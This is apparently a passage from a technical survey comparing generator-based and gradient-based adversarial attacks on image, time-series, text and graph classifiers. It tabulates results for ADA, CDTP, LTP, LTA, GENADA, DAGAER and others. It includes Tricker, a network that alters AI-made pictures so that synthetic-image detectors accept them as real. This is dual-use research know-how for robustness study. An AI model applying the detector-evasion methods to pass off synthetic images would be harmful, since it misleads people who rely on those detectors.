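Kim and colleagues trained each generator for 100 passes over 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, with a budget of 16/255. They compared ADA with five gradient attacks, each limited to ten steps. The "ensemble" in the table is a single victim that combines the raw scores of all the networks except the surrogate:

| Surrogate | ADA, on surrogate | FIA, on surrogate | ADA, unseen ensemble | FIA, unseen ensemble | MI-FGSM, unseen ensemble |
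|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 85.3% | 77.6% | 35.7% |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7% | 95.0% | 79.5% | 78.3% | 44.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 93.0% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 74.8% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-v2 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 80.6% | 74.1% | 44.4% |

FIA, which disturbs features that matter for recognising the object, was the strongest competing attack in every row. ADA beat it by an average of 6.6 points on the unseen ensembles. On the surrogates, each attack did better twice, so ADA did not consistently give up white-box strength for transfer.

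Varied noise accounts for only a small part of ADA's gain over MI-FGSM, and most of the gain seems to come from the choice of features to attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA gains 41.9 points over MI-FGSM while producing one noise per image, and ADA adds another 7.7.

ADA's lead over FIA was larger when the victim differed more from the surrogate, as Kim and colleagues' account predicts. The lead averaged 2.0 points among the three Inception networks and 7.3 points between networks of different families. But FIA did better on three of the 16 single victims, once by 10.9 points.

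ADA's generator also learned from a million presentations of training images before the test, while the gradient attacks used only the image they were attacking. Ten steps may not have suited all the rival attacks either. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) traces the ten-step convention to MI-FGSM and reports that the best number of steps differs between attacks. VMI-FGSM, one of the five rivals here, kept improving with more steps.

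ADA led FIA by an average of 7.7 points with smaller budgets of 4, 8 and 12 brightness steps. Both attacks were much weaker against two adversarially trained classifiers when Inception-ResNet-v2 was the surrogate. ADA succeeded on 46.2% of images against the two combined and FIA on 41.6%, although FIA did slightly better against one of them. In a wider independent benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ADA averaged 44.05%, well behind the best attacks of either kind.

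### Whether the diversity loss helps transfer

Kim and colleagues tested their argument most directly by varying only the weight of L_div. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, fixed the attention weight at 10 and tried diversity weights of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Success on unseen classifiers generally rose with the weight, peaked at 1,000 and fell at 10,000. Kim (2023), in a master's thesis of the same title, explains that success fell because the generator made the features vary but no longer disrupted them effectively.

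A diversity weight of 100 gave the best result on Inception-v4, a close relative of the surrogate, but significantly worse results on the other unseen classifiers. This supports the overfitting account, since less variety apparently left the noise better fitted to the Inception design. However, a lower attention weight had the same effect, so the pattern is not specific to diversity.

In the sweep over attention weights, raising the weight above 10 made the attack worse, which suggests that L_div does more than add pressure on the attention maps. But Kim and colleagues ran that sweep with the diversity weight already at 1,000. Repeating it with no diversity loss would show whether a heavier attention loss could produce the same gain.

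The researchers also don't mention using a separate set of victim networks to choose the weights. If they picked a weight of 1,000 because it worked best on the networks in the main test, those networks were not entirely unseen. The bias is probably small, since the same weight worked with three other surrogates.

A second experiment moved the diversity loss to different places, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate:

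| Version of ADA | Success on the unseen ensemble |
|---|---|
| Diversity loss on pixels | 74.8% |
| Diversity loss on features | 82.5% |
| Diversity loss on attention maps, no channel normalisation | 82.9% |
| Full attack | 85.9% |

With the diversity loss on pixels, ADA matches FIA's 74.8% and loses its lead. Pixel diversity alone is evidently a poor goal for a transfer attack, and it also did little for PGD's random restarts. The result for ADA may overstate the drop, because distances between pixels have a different scale and Kim and colleagues don't mention adjusting the weight of 1,000 to suit them.

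The second and third rows are almost equal, so attention maps alone brought little benefit over plain features. The final three-point gain came when Kim and colleagues added channel normalisation, and it may come from treating the channels equally rather than from attention itself.

Kim and colleagues also measured how far the noise moved the classifiers' features from their values on clean images. On the surrogate, Inception-v3, the average distance was 0.978 for FIA and 0.859 for ADA. On the unseen ResNet-v2, it was 0.693 for FIA and 0.963 for ADA. In a two-dimensional plot, FIA's attacked features formed a dense cluster, while ADA's were widely spread. The distances confirm that ADA's noise carries over better to ResNet-v2, but they don't show how much of this is due to the diversity loss and how much to using a trained generator. A trained generator may help by itself, since the one that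 Yang, Dong and colleagues trained for chosen target classes had no diversity loss and also transferred far better than gradient attacks.

Pictures in the thesis show that different codes can cause the same photograph to be given different wrong labels. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often this happens, or how much the success rate would rise if the attacker tried several codes on each image. That increase would measure how much varied noise helps at the time of the attack.

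### Training a classifier on ADA's noise

As further evidence of diversity, Kim and colleagues trained Inception-v3 classifiers on different kinds of noise. They used Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, with 7,332 images for training and 1,349 for testing. The columns give accuracy on clean images and under four attacks, where BIM is the basic iterative method:

| Noise used in training | Clean | PGD | BIM | FGSM | ADA |
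|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.85% | 2.59% | 2.89% | 35.51% | 4.45% |
| FGSM | 79.24% | 83.99% | 81.02% | 82.25% | 83.77% |
| PGD | 85.84% | 85.54% | 85.62% | 84.73% | 85.10% |
| ADA without diversity loss | 89.18% | 86.66% | 85.62% | 80.80% | 86.95% |
| ADA with diversity loss | 90.88% | 89.25% | 88.21% | 85.92% | 89.62% |

The diversity loss raises accuracy by an average of 3.24 points across the four attacks. The largest gain is 5.12 points, under FGSM, and clean accuracy rises by 1.70 points. Given the number of test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gains of about 2.6 points under the other three attacks are less certain.

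These figures are weak evidence about white-box robustness, because Kim and colleagues built all the test noise on the undefended classifier in the first row. An attacker with access to a defended classifier would compute new noise against it. The old noise had become weak by comparison. PGD noise lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the FGSM-trained classifier was almost five points more accurate on images with PGD noise than on clean ones. Yet in Dong and colleagues' tests, white-box PGD fooled a classifier trained on one-step noise almost every time. The Caltech101 experiment therefore supports only the claim that training on more varied noise improved resistance to noise transferred from one undefended classifier.

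## A 2026 benchmark of generators and gradient attacks on unseen models

Kim and colleagues compared the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) with five gradient attacks, mostly on convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues later reran more than a hundred transfer attacks with the same images and perturbation budget, and their target models included transformers and defended models. The two best generators beat most of the gradient attacks, but not the best ones. ADA ranked sixth of the seven generators.

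### One setting for every attack

The test uses 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and a budget of 16/255. Gradient attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255, and the surrogate is a ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise. The eight standard models are the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). There are also five defences:

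- AT is an adversarially trained classifier.
- HGD cleans each image with a denoiser that learned to restore the classifier's internal features.
- RS, or randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and combines the answers.
- NRP cleans the image with a separately trained purifying network.
- DiffPure cleans the image with a diffusion model.

### Gradient attacks designed to transfer

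I-FGSM, a plain form of PGD, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but averaged only 27.7% over all 13 models. MI-FGSM adds momentum by keeping a running total g of the gradients:

new g = μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

new x = Π( x + α · sign( new g ) )

The division scales each gradient so that its absolute values sum to 1. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. I-FGSM brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again. MI-FGSM's running totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so it brightens the pixel every time. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may come from a quirk of the surrogate, no longer changes the direction of the update. MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%.

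VMI-FGSM also samples random points near the current image. Before updating the running total, it adds a correction to the current gradient:

V = average gradient at nearby points − gradient at the current image

In Wang and colleagues' version, the current gradient cancels out, so each step follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. This raised average success to 52.7%. GRA also averages nearby gradients, and it penalises pixels whose gradient changes sign between consecutive steps. Its average success was 67.9%.

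Newer gradient attacks score higher. MEF searches for flat regions, where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby point, and averaged 77.5%. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image, and averaged 91.2%. Both output a single noise pattern, so an attack can transfer well without producing varied noise.

Some later attacks, such as AI-FGTM (36.3% on average) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), do worse than VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that papers have compared new attacks with weak baselines.

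### CDTP: training on paintings and comics

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues designed a generator, CDTP, for attackers who have no photographs like those the victim classifies. They trained separate versions on 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images, 10,000 chest X-rays and the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. The generator redraws the whole image, and the attacker then clips the result to the budget.

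Its relativistic loss applies cross-entropy to the change in the classifier's raw scores, where x′ is the attacked image:

loss = cross-entropy( f(x′) − f(x), y )

Suppose a cat photograph scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, and the noise lowers the cat score to 4. Ordinary cross-entropy uses the new scores (4, 3, 1), which still give cat a probability of 0.71 and a slope of size 0.29 with respect to the cat score. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores (−1, 0, 0), which give cat a value of 0.16 and a slope of size 0.84. The generator therefore gets a stronger training signal while the classifier is still right.

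With a ResNet-152 surrogate and paintings as training images, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four unseen networks by 7 to 9 percentage points. The kind of training image had a surprisingly modest effect. With the same surrogate and a budget of 10/255, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 95.4% after training on photographs, 88.9% after comics and 87.0% after paintings. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, the generator trained on comics had a higher fooling rate than the one trained on photographs (58.2% compared with 52.6%).

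Naseer and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet surrogate with ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia. At 16/255, a generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet fooled VGG-19 on 62.1% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 34.5%. Random Gaussian noise fooled them on 33.8% and 25.8%, so the generator added fairly little on ResNet-50.

In their comparison with gradient attacks, which used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the paintings generator succeeded on 98.9% to 99.8% of images on three unseen ordinary networks. MI-FGSM succeeded on 38.7% to 47.1%, and TI-DIM, which also resizes and shifts images during the search, on 59.2% to 75.2%. Stronger gradient attacks have since closed most of that gap.

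Longer training made the generator better against ordinary classifiers but worse against adversarially trained ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when they attacked adversarially trained models. Smoothing the noise had a similar trade-off. It raised the attack's success rate on one adversarially trained network from 64.8% to 75.9% but lowered it on the ordinary version from 99.8% to 97.6%.

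### LTP: pushing middle-layer features apart

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, removed class scores from the loss. Their generator, LTP, maximises

‖ f_l(x′) − f_l(x) ‖²

where f_l(x) holds the surrogate's feature maps at a middle layer l. This is the squared distance between the features of the attacked and clean images, so training needs no labels.

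The main idea is to disrupt features in the network's middle layers. Early layers detect edges and colours, which small noise hardly changes. The last layers respond to whole objects in ways that differ between networks. Middle layers respond to textures, and Nakka and Salzmann found that their filters are similar across architectures and even across tasks. Noise that disrupts these features in one network should therefore disrupt them in another.

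Generators were trained against each of five surrogate networks in turn and tested on the other four, with a budget of 10/255. LTP's average fooling rate was 86.8%, compared with 76.5% for CDTP and 73.5% for the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. Training on 40,000 comics images instead of 1.2 million photographs raised LTP's average to 90.8%. When trained on photographs, all three generators improved little beyond about 5,000 images.

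LTP has no latent code, and its noise may vary little from image to image. According to *NAT* (2025), generators of this type often output much the same pattern for every photograph. Training generators to disturb single channels of the surrogate gave more varied noise and better transfer. The noise varied because the generators had different targets inside the network, and training did not reward distance between outputs.

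### Average success

The other generators in the benchmark use different training signals. GE-AdvGAN adds a step to AdvGAN's training that alters the attacked images' frequencies and uses the sign of the resulting gradients. DSVA trains against two transformers that learned from unlabelled images, one capturing overall structure and the other local texture. Unlike a trained generator, DiffAttack runs a new search of a diffusion model's latent space for each image.

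The last column below gives the averages from Wang and colleagues. The other columns group their results by victim and leave out ResNet-50:

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
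| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.07% |
| CDTP | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.64% |
| DSVA | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.52% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.24% |
| DiffAttack | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.19% |
| ADA | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.05% |

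LTP does very well against convolutional networks, narrowly beating even OPS. It does less well against transformers and worse still against defences, where GRA beats it despite a lower overall average. An attacker who expects an undefended convolutional victim has good reason to use LTP, but OPS looks like the better choice if the victim is defended or unknown.

### Where the diversity-based attack fails

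ADA's average conceals large differences between victims:

| Victim | I-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | ADA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 70.8% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 66.9% | 80.6% | 98.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 57.3% | 75.9% | 98.8% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 31.9% | 18.1% | 53.5% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 69.7% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 98.4% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 53.5% | 39.5% | 94.1% |
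| AT | 39.7% | 41.9% | 38.4% | 41.1% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 47.5% | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| RS | 26.2% | 30.5% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 61.3% | 32.2% | 69.8% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 22.9% | 26.3% | 26.0% |

ADA beats VMI-FGSM by 14 to 19 points on the three convolutional networks but loses to it on all four transformers, by almost 27 points on PiT. Kim and colleagues' main test included no transformers, so it couldn't have shown this weakness. As in their test, ADA outperforms FIA, their strongest gradient attack, on convolutional networks, averaging 82.0% here compared with FIA's 59.1%.

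The attention loss may explain part of the failure on transformers, because Zou and colleagues found that transformers seem to rely on different image regions than convolutional networks do. But a generator trained on a convolutional surrogate can still fool some transformers, since LTP reached 94% or more on Swin and Visformer.

ADA's 1.4% success rate against HGD is harder to explain. It is the lowest of any untargeted attack on that defence, below even I-FGSM's. CDTP and LTP succeeded against HGD more than 94% of the time, so the denoiser doesn't remove generator noise in general. It may remove the particular patterns that ADA produces, but checking this would require comparing the images before and after denoising.

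The diversity loss didn't make ADA competitive with LTP, which beat ADA on 11 of the 12 victims using a simple feature distance and no latent code. The benchmark has no version of ADA without the diversity loss, so these results don't isolate the loss's effect.

### How fair the comparison is

Each average includes the ResNet-50, which is the surrogate for the gradient attacks, so they almost always succeed against it. Excluding it lowers the averages to 21.7% for I-FGSM (from 27.7%), 65.4% for GRA, 75.7% for MEF and 73.0% for LTP, but the order stays the same.

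It is less clear which surrogates the generators were trained against. All five trained generators did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and for ADA the gap was almost 18 points. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ADA succeeded on its own surrogate at least 93% of the time, far above its 71.7% on ResNet-50 in the benchmark. At least some of the benchmark's generators were therefore probably trained against a network other than ResNet-50. Nakka and Salzmann didn't use a ResNet-50 in their main experiments either, and LTP's average fooling rate on unseen networks ranged from 71.6% with a VGG-16 surrogate to 94.9% with a DenseNet121. That range is much wider than the 2.4-point gap between LTP and MEF in the benchmark, so a different surrogate could easily reverse their order.

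As in Kim and colleagues' test, the generators also had the advantage of training images. That advantage is limited, though, since LTP needed only about 5,000 photographs and also worked with comics. It matters most if the attacker has little data or only a few images to attack. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that generators attack quickly but require extra, complicated training.

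DRA belongs to a separate class because it changes the surrogate. It fine-tunes the network so that its gradients better match how real images of each class are distributed, before attacking it. This raises success on the adversarially trained model to 70.8%, compared with 49.7% for GRA. A generator could also train against such a surrogate and might gain as much, so DRA's 86.4% is not fair evidence that gradient attacks outperform generators.

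Wang and colleagues warn against comparing categories directly, because attackers can combine methods from several of them. They also recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, which can be a lot for attacks that average many gradients at every step. Researchers should also save attacked images in ordinary formats before testing them, they advise, because rounding to whole brightness steps can weaken noise that worked in floating-point numbers. An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), also ran more than 30 attacks under common conditions.

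I-FGSM reached 39.7% on AT and LTP 41.1%, although their average success rates are 47 points apart. Attack success rates include images that the victim misclassifies without noise. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers make many such errors, which probably account for most of both figures. The same may apply to RS, where the two attacks scored 26.2% and 29.4%. CDTP's 42.1% on AT is also much lower than the 64.8% to 74.6% that its paintings version achieved in 2019, but the adversarially trained networks in that test were trained on one-step noise, which is usually a weaker defence.

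### Making an unseen model choose a particular class

Targeted transfer is much harder. Wang and colleagues gave gradient attacks 300 steps for it and counted only images that the victim assigned to the requested class:

| Targeted attack | Method | Average, all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Gradient | 14.8% |
| AIM | Generator | 23.2% |
| TTP | Generator | 29.9% |
| CFM | Gradient | 37.7% |
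| Everywhere | Gradient | 41.3% |
| M3D | Generator | 46.8% |
| L2T | Gradient | 56.6% |

TTP is a later generator from CDTP's inventors. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains it so that the surrogate's outputs for attacked images match the surrogate's outputs for real images of the target class. This gives the generator more information than a class label alone. But each target class needs its own generator, whereas a gradient attack can switch to any other class without new training. Naseer, Khan and colleagues released separate generators for ten classes, including goose, parachute and fire engine.

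M3D trains its generator against two classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them. Noise that exploits a peculiarity of one classifier will probably make the two disagree, so this objective favours noise that works on both. AIM (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) gives the generator an additional image to supply features of the target class, but it transferred less well than TTP in the benchmark.

Yang and colleagues had found a large advantage for their generator over the Logit attack, and M3D has a similar lead over that attack here. But L2T, a gradient attack that learns which image transformations to combine at each step, beats M3D by almost ten points, even though it was designed for untargeted use. The advantage of generators in targeted transfer thus depends heavily on which gradient attack they are compared with.

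Defences stop most of these attacks. The three generators reached the target class at most 0.2% of the time on AT and 3.5% on NRP, although M3D succeeded on 80.2% of images against HGD. L2T did no better than the generators on AT. OPS reportedly reached 45.2% on AT but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, so its targeted results on defended models look doubtful.

Recent generators cover many classes with one network, as Han and colleagues' MAN did. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes newer designs, some of which take a text description of the target class instead of its label.

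### Searching inside a pretrained image generator

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) combines a gradient search with a pretrained generative network. Its attack, LTA, encodes each photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, optimises the encoded version for 150 steps, and decodes the result. At each step, it averages the surrogate's loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes, so the noise contains mostly broad patterns rather than fine texture.

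With a ResNet-50 surrogate, LTA averaged 89.9% over nine undefended models, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the next-best method tested, and 51.1% for DiffAttack. Its lead was larger on transformers, at 86.5% compared with 72.8% for the next-best method. Over the five defences, it averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the next-best method.

However, LTA doesn't strictly enforce the budget of 16/255. It adds a penalty when pixels exceed the limit, whereas the other attacks usually clip them. Its images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, of 22.3 decibels. The ratio would be at least 24.0 if every pixel stayed within 16 brightness steps of the original. LTA's average corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps, so many pixels must exceed the limit. Some of LTA's lead may come from this extra noise.

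Shaar and colleagues also asked eight people whether individual images were original or modified. They judged clean photographs original 91.5% of the time, DiffAttack's images 57.0%, LTA's 19.0% and P2FA's 11.5%. The study was small, but it suggests that people can often see noise at the budget used throughout this benchmark. DiffAttack's success rate is low partly because it is designed to make attacked images look natural.

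## Generators on time series, text, graphs and detectors of synthetic images

Almost all the comparisons so far used image classifiers, which suit PGD well. A slightly brighter pixel is still valid, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Time series also allow small changes, but text doesn't, because words are discrete and an attacker can't change "good" by a tiny amount to get another word.

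### GENADA on time series

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) attacks binary time-series classifiers. Its one-pass generator uses the basic formula, ε · tanh(G(x)), and the usual training against a frozen classifier.

At attack time, the sign function replaces tanh, so every point in the series moves by exactly ε. Tanh would leave part of the budget unused wherever the network's raw output is small. The sign function wouldn't work in training because it is flat on both sides of zero and passes back no gradient.

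In the two-pixel example, with a budget of 0.1, tanh turns raw outputs of −0.5 and 0.1 into noise of (−0.046, 0.010), which gives a score of 0.098, so the attack fails. The sign function turns the same outputs into (−0.10, 0.10), the strongest noise within the budget. Switching to the sign function is risky because it also raises outputs near zero to full strength, although they only weakly favor a direction, and the effect of the resulting noise was never measured during training.

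The iterative generator runs T times on each series:

new x = Clip( x + (ε/T) · a( G(x) ) )

Here the function a is tanh during training and the sign function during the attack. Unlike L2L-DA, this generator gets no loss gradient between steps. To save memory, training passes gradients back through only the last three steps. Training starts with three-step attacks and adds a step each epoch until it reaches T, usually 5 or 15.

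Baronov and colleagues used three small datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. GunPoint has 50 training series, PowerCons 180 and Strawberry 613. They compared the generators with FGSM and ten steps of I-FGSM on three classifiers: a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). These are the fooling rates:

| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | I-FGSM | One-pass generator | Iterative generator |
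|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
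| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

I-FGSM does best in six of the nine rows and averages 79.9%, compared with 70.8% for the one-pass generator and 73.7% for the iterative one. The generators' figures somewhat overstate their performance, since each is the best result from several network designs.

The first row looks like a failure of I-FGSM rather than a success for generators. Ten steps should not do worse than one, so the step size may have been wrong or the classifier's gradients may have been masked. Random restarts or another loss might have fixed this. Without that row, I-FGSM beats the one-pass generator by 11 points.

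Running the generator repeatedly helped in four rows and hurt in five. An iterative generator could match the one-pass version by giving the same output at every step, so the drop from 97.3% to 53.0% on Strawberry must come from how the iterative generator was trained.

Baronov and colleagues report that both generators were faster than the gradient attacks. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so ten steps of I-FGSM take about as much as 30 forward passes. If the generator were as large as the classifier, one pass would be about 30 times as fast as I-FGSM, but 15 passes would be only about twice as fast. For audio, *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020) reports that a one-pass generator was 214 times as fast as a leading attack that optimises noise for each recording, with comparable success.

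Baronov and colleagues also trained generators to copy stored I-FGSM noise, so training required no further gradients from the classifier. These generators keep tanh at attack time because the stored noise includes values between −ε and ε. On Strawberry, the best generators nearly matched I-FGSM, and one design beat it on two classifiers. Weaker designs did much worse on GunPoint, which has only 50 examples to copy.

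A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why a generator can come close to the best noise. According to one step of its proof, if the generator's noise is always within a distance η of the best noise, its loss is at most Lη²/2 below the best loss, where L measures the curvature of the loss. The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample. Its loss has no curvature, so L is zero, yet the noise (−0.10, 0.05) is 0.05 away from the best corner and has a loss 0.05 lower. The best noise usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising, so small errors by the generator reduce the loss more than the theorem suggests.

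There is little evidence on transfer, meaning whether noise trained against one classifier fools another. Baronov and colleagues say that their generators still work when the generator and the classifier have different designs, but that does not test transfer. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) came closer by training a generator against a student network that imitated the classifier under attack, on 42 UCR datasets.

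### Tricker on detectors of synthetic images

A detector of synthetic images is a classifier with two labels, real and AI-made. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on pictures from five image-making models. Their network, Tricker, redraws an AI-made picture so that a detector accepts it as real. They trained one Tricker for each of the 20 pairs of detector and image-making model, with 4,000 pictures for training and 2,000 others for testing.

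The main baselines were MIG and MuMoDIG, two gradient attacks designed to transfer between models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Recall, the share of AI-generated images that the detector catches, averaged 90.4% before any attack. Lower recall means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Recall, attacked detector | Recall, unseen detectors | Root-mean-square change (brightness steps) | Structural similarity | Seconds per picture |
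|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricker | 0.71% | 68.0% | 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| MIG | 1.56% | 45.8% | 7.2 | 0.83 | 0.37–15.78 |
| MuMoDIG | 0.35% | 51.1% | 5.7 | 0.87 | 0.49–5.55 |

PGD reduced the attacked detector's recall to 2.9% on average. Recall fell to zero on three of the four detectors, so only the fourth had any recall left. With full access, all four attacks defeat these detectors almost completely.

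Tricker has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, so image quality is the only way to compare the size of its changes with those of the other attacks. Its image quality varied less across detectors. On one detector, the gradient attacks changed pictures much less than Tricker did (1.5 to 1.9 brightness steps compared with 6.4). On two others, they changed pictures more, by about 10 steps compared with Tricker's 3.6 and 6.8.

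Training a Tricker took about 2.4 hours on average, so it saved time overall only after 608 to 7,956 pictures, depending on the detector and the rival attack. Awad and colleagues didn't time PGD, which is probably faster than MIG and MuMoDIG, so a Tricker would probably need more pictures to save time compared with PGD.

A Tricker trained on pictures from one image model usually worked on pictures from the others. This suggests that it exploits weaknesses of the detector rather than peculiarities of one image model's pictures. The weakest reported case left the detector's recall at 42.6%.

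Tricker transferred less well to unseen detectors. This reverses the order found on unseen image classifiers, where trained generators such as LTP beat most gradient attacks. But Tricker's training had no objective that encouraged transfer, so the result is weak evidence against generators in general. Transfer from one detector to another also didn't imply transfer back. Between one pair of detectors, recall was 6.2% in one direction and 96.4% in the other.

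Ordinary compression, blurring and resizing also weakened Tricker more than they weakened MIG and MuMoDIG. With Tricker, the attacked detector's recall rose to between 13.9% and 59.2%, depending on the operation. With the other two, it stayed below 3%, except after blurring, when it reached 25% for MIG and 37% for MuMoDIG. Part of the rise with Tricker occurred because these averages include pictures from image models that it had not trained on.

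### One design for images, text and graphs

GENADA and Tricker take no random input, so each trained network gives one result per input. *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks Using Generative Models* (Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton, 2019) presents DAGAER, a generator with a latent code, and applies the same overall design to three kinds of data. An encoder reads the input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. The attacker draws a code from that distribution, and a decoder turns it into noise. A final function combines the noise with the input. Only the encoder, the decoder and the final function change with the kind of data.

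Training rewards misclassification and penalises large noise. A further term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, which stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. This term doesn't reward different noise for different codes, so the decoder could still ignore the code and produce the same noise every time. The decoder receives information about the input only through the code, so if every input had exactly the same distribution of codes, the noise would be universal, like NAG's.

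### Why words are harder than pixels

A text classifier represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can compute the loss gradient for those numbers and take a PGD step, but the result usually matches no word's embedding. Suppose embeddings had one number each, with "good" at 1.0, "fine" at 0.6 and "bad" at −1.0. A step of 0.1 down from "good" gives 0.9, and the nearest word is still "good", so the text doesn't change. The nearest-word lookup also has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a generator can't be trained by backpropagating through it.

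DAGAER replaces the lookup in training with a weighted average of all the words' embeddings. The weight of word w is

exp( α_w / τ ) / sum of exp( α_v / τ ) over all words v

where α_w must be larger for words closer to the altered embedding. If "fine" has a closeness of 0.9 and "good" 0.8, and there are no other words, τ = 1 gives them weights of 52% and 48%. At τ = 0.01, "fine" gets 99.995%. Training starts at 1 and lowers τ to 0.01, so the average is smooth at first and later almost a real word.

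Bose and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews and let DAGAER change at most 15% of the words. They took the figures for the two gradient attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, from an earlier paper:

| Attack | Training reviews, altered embeddings | Training reviews, real words | Test reviews, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88% | 32% | – |
| DeepFool | 45% | 36% | – |
| DAGAER, no weighted average | 94% | 9% | 20% |
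| DAGAER, weighted average | 58% | 71% | 61% |

Attacks that ignore the discrete step fail, whether they use a generator or gradients. DAGAER's advantage comes from training through an approximation of that step. The altered reviews don't read well, though. In one, "not so well written" became "not so well vanilla".

For graphs, Bose and colleagues attacked a network that classifies papers in two citation datasets, Cora and CiteSeer. Their method, DAGAER, adds noise to the papers' features and leaves the links between papers, which are discrete, unchanged. When it could alter only five neighbours of each target, DAGAER succeeded on 62% of targets in Cora and 54% in CiteSeer, compared with 33% and 38% for Nettack, a gradient-based attack. When the attacks could alter the target itself, Nettack succeeded on 99% of targets in both datasets, and DAGAER on 88% in Cora and 81% in CiteSeer.

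Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran over 453,000 experiments for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* and found that the choice of targets and the training of the victim model can completely distort comparisons between attacks, so graph results from this period need careful interpretation. They didn't test DAGAER.

### What the latent code adds

The latent code lets an attacker try again after a failure. Bose and colleagues drew up to 100 new codes for each test input that had survived the first attempt. This fooled the classifier on 71% of the surviving CIFAR-10 images. They describe the gain on IMDB as 60%, which must also be a share of the survivors, since the first attempt had already succeeded on 61% of reviews. On that reading, the totals are roughly as follows:

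| Test data | Version without randomness | DAGAER, first attempt | DAGAER, with up to 100 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 81% | 94% |
| IMDB | 45% | 61% | 84% |
| Cora, target altered | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| CiteSeer, target altered | 92% | 82% | 93% |

This is more direct evidence than NAG, ADT or ADA provided that varied noise is useful during an attack. The retries help most on images and text, and on graphs they mainly make up for a weaker first attempt. Bose and colleagues don't report how much the noises differ.

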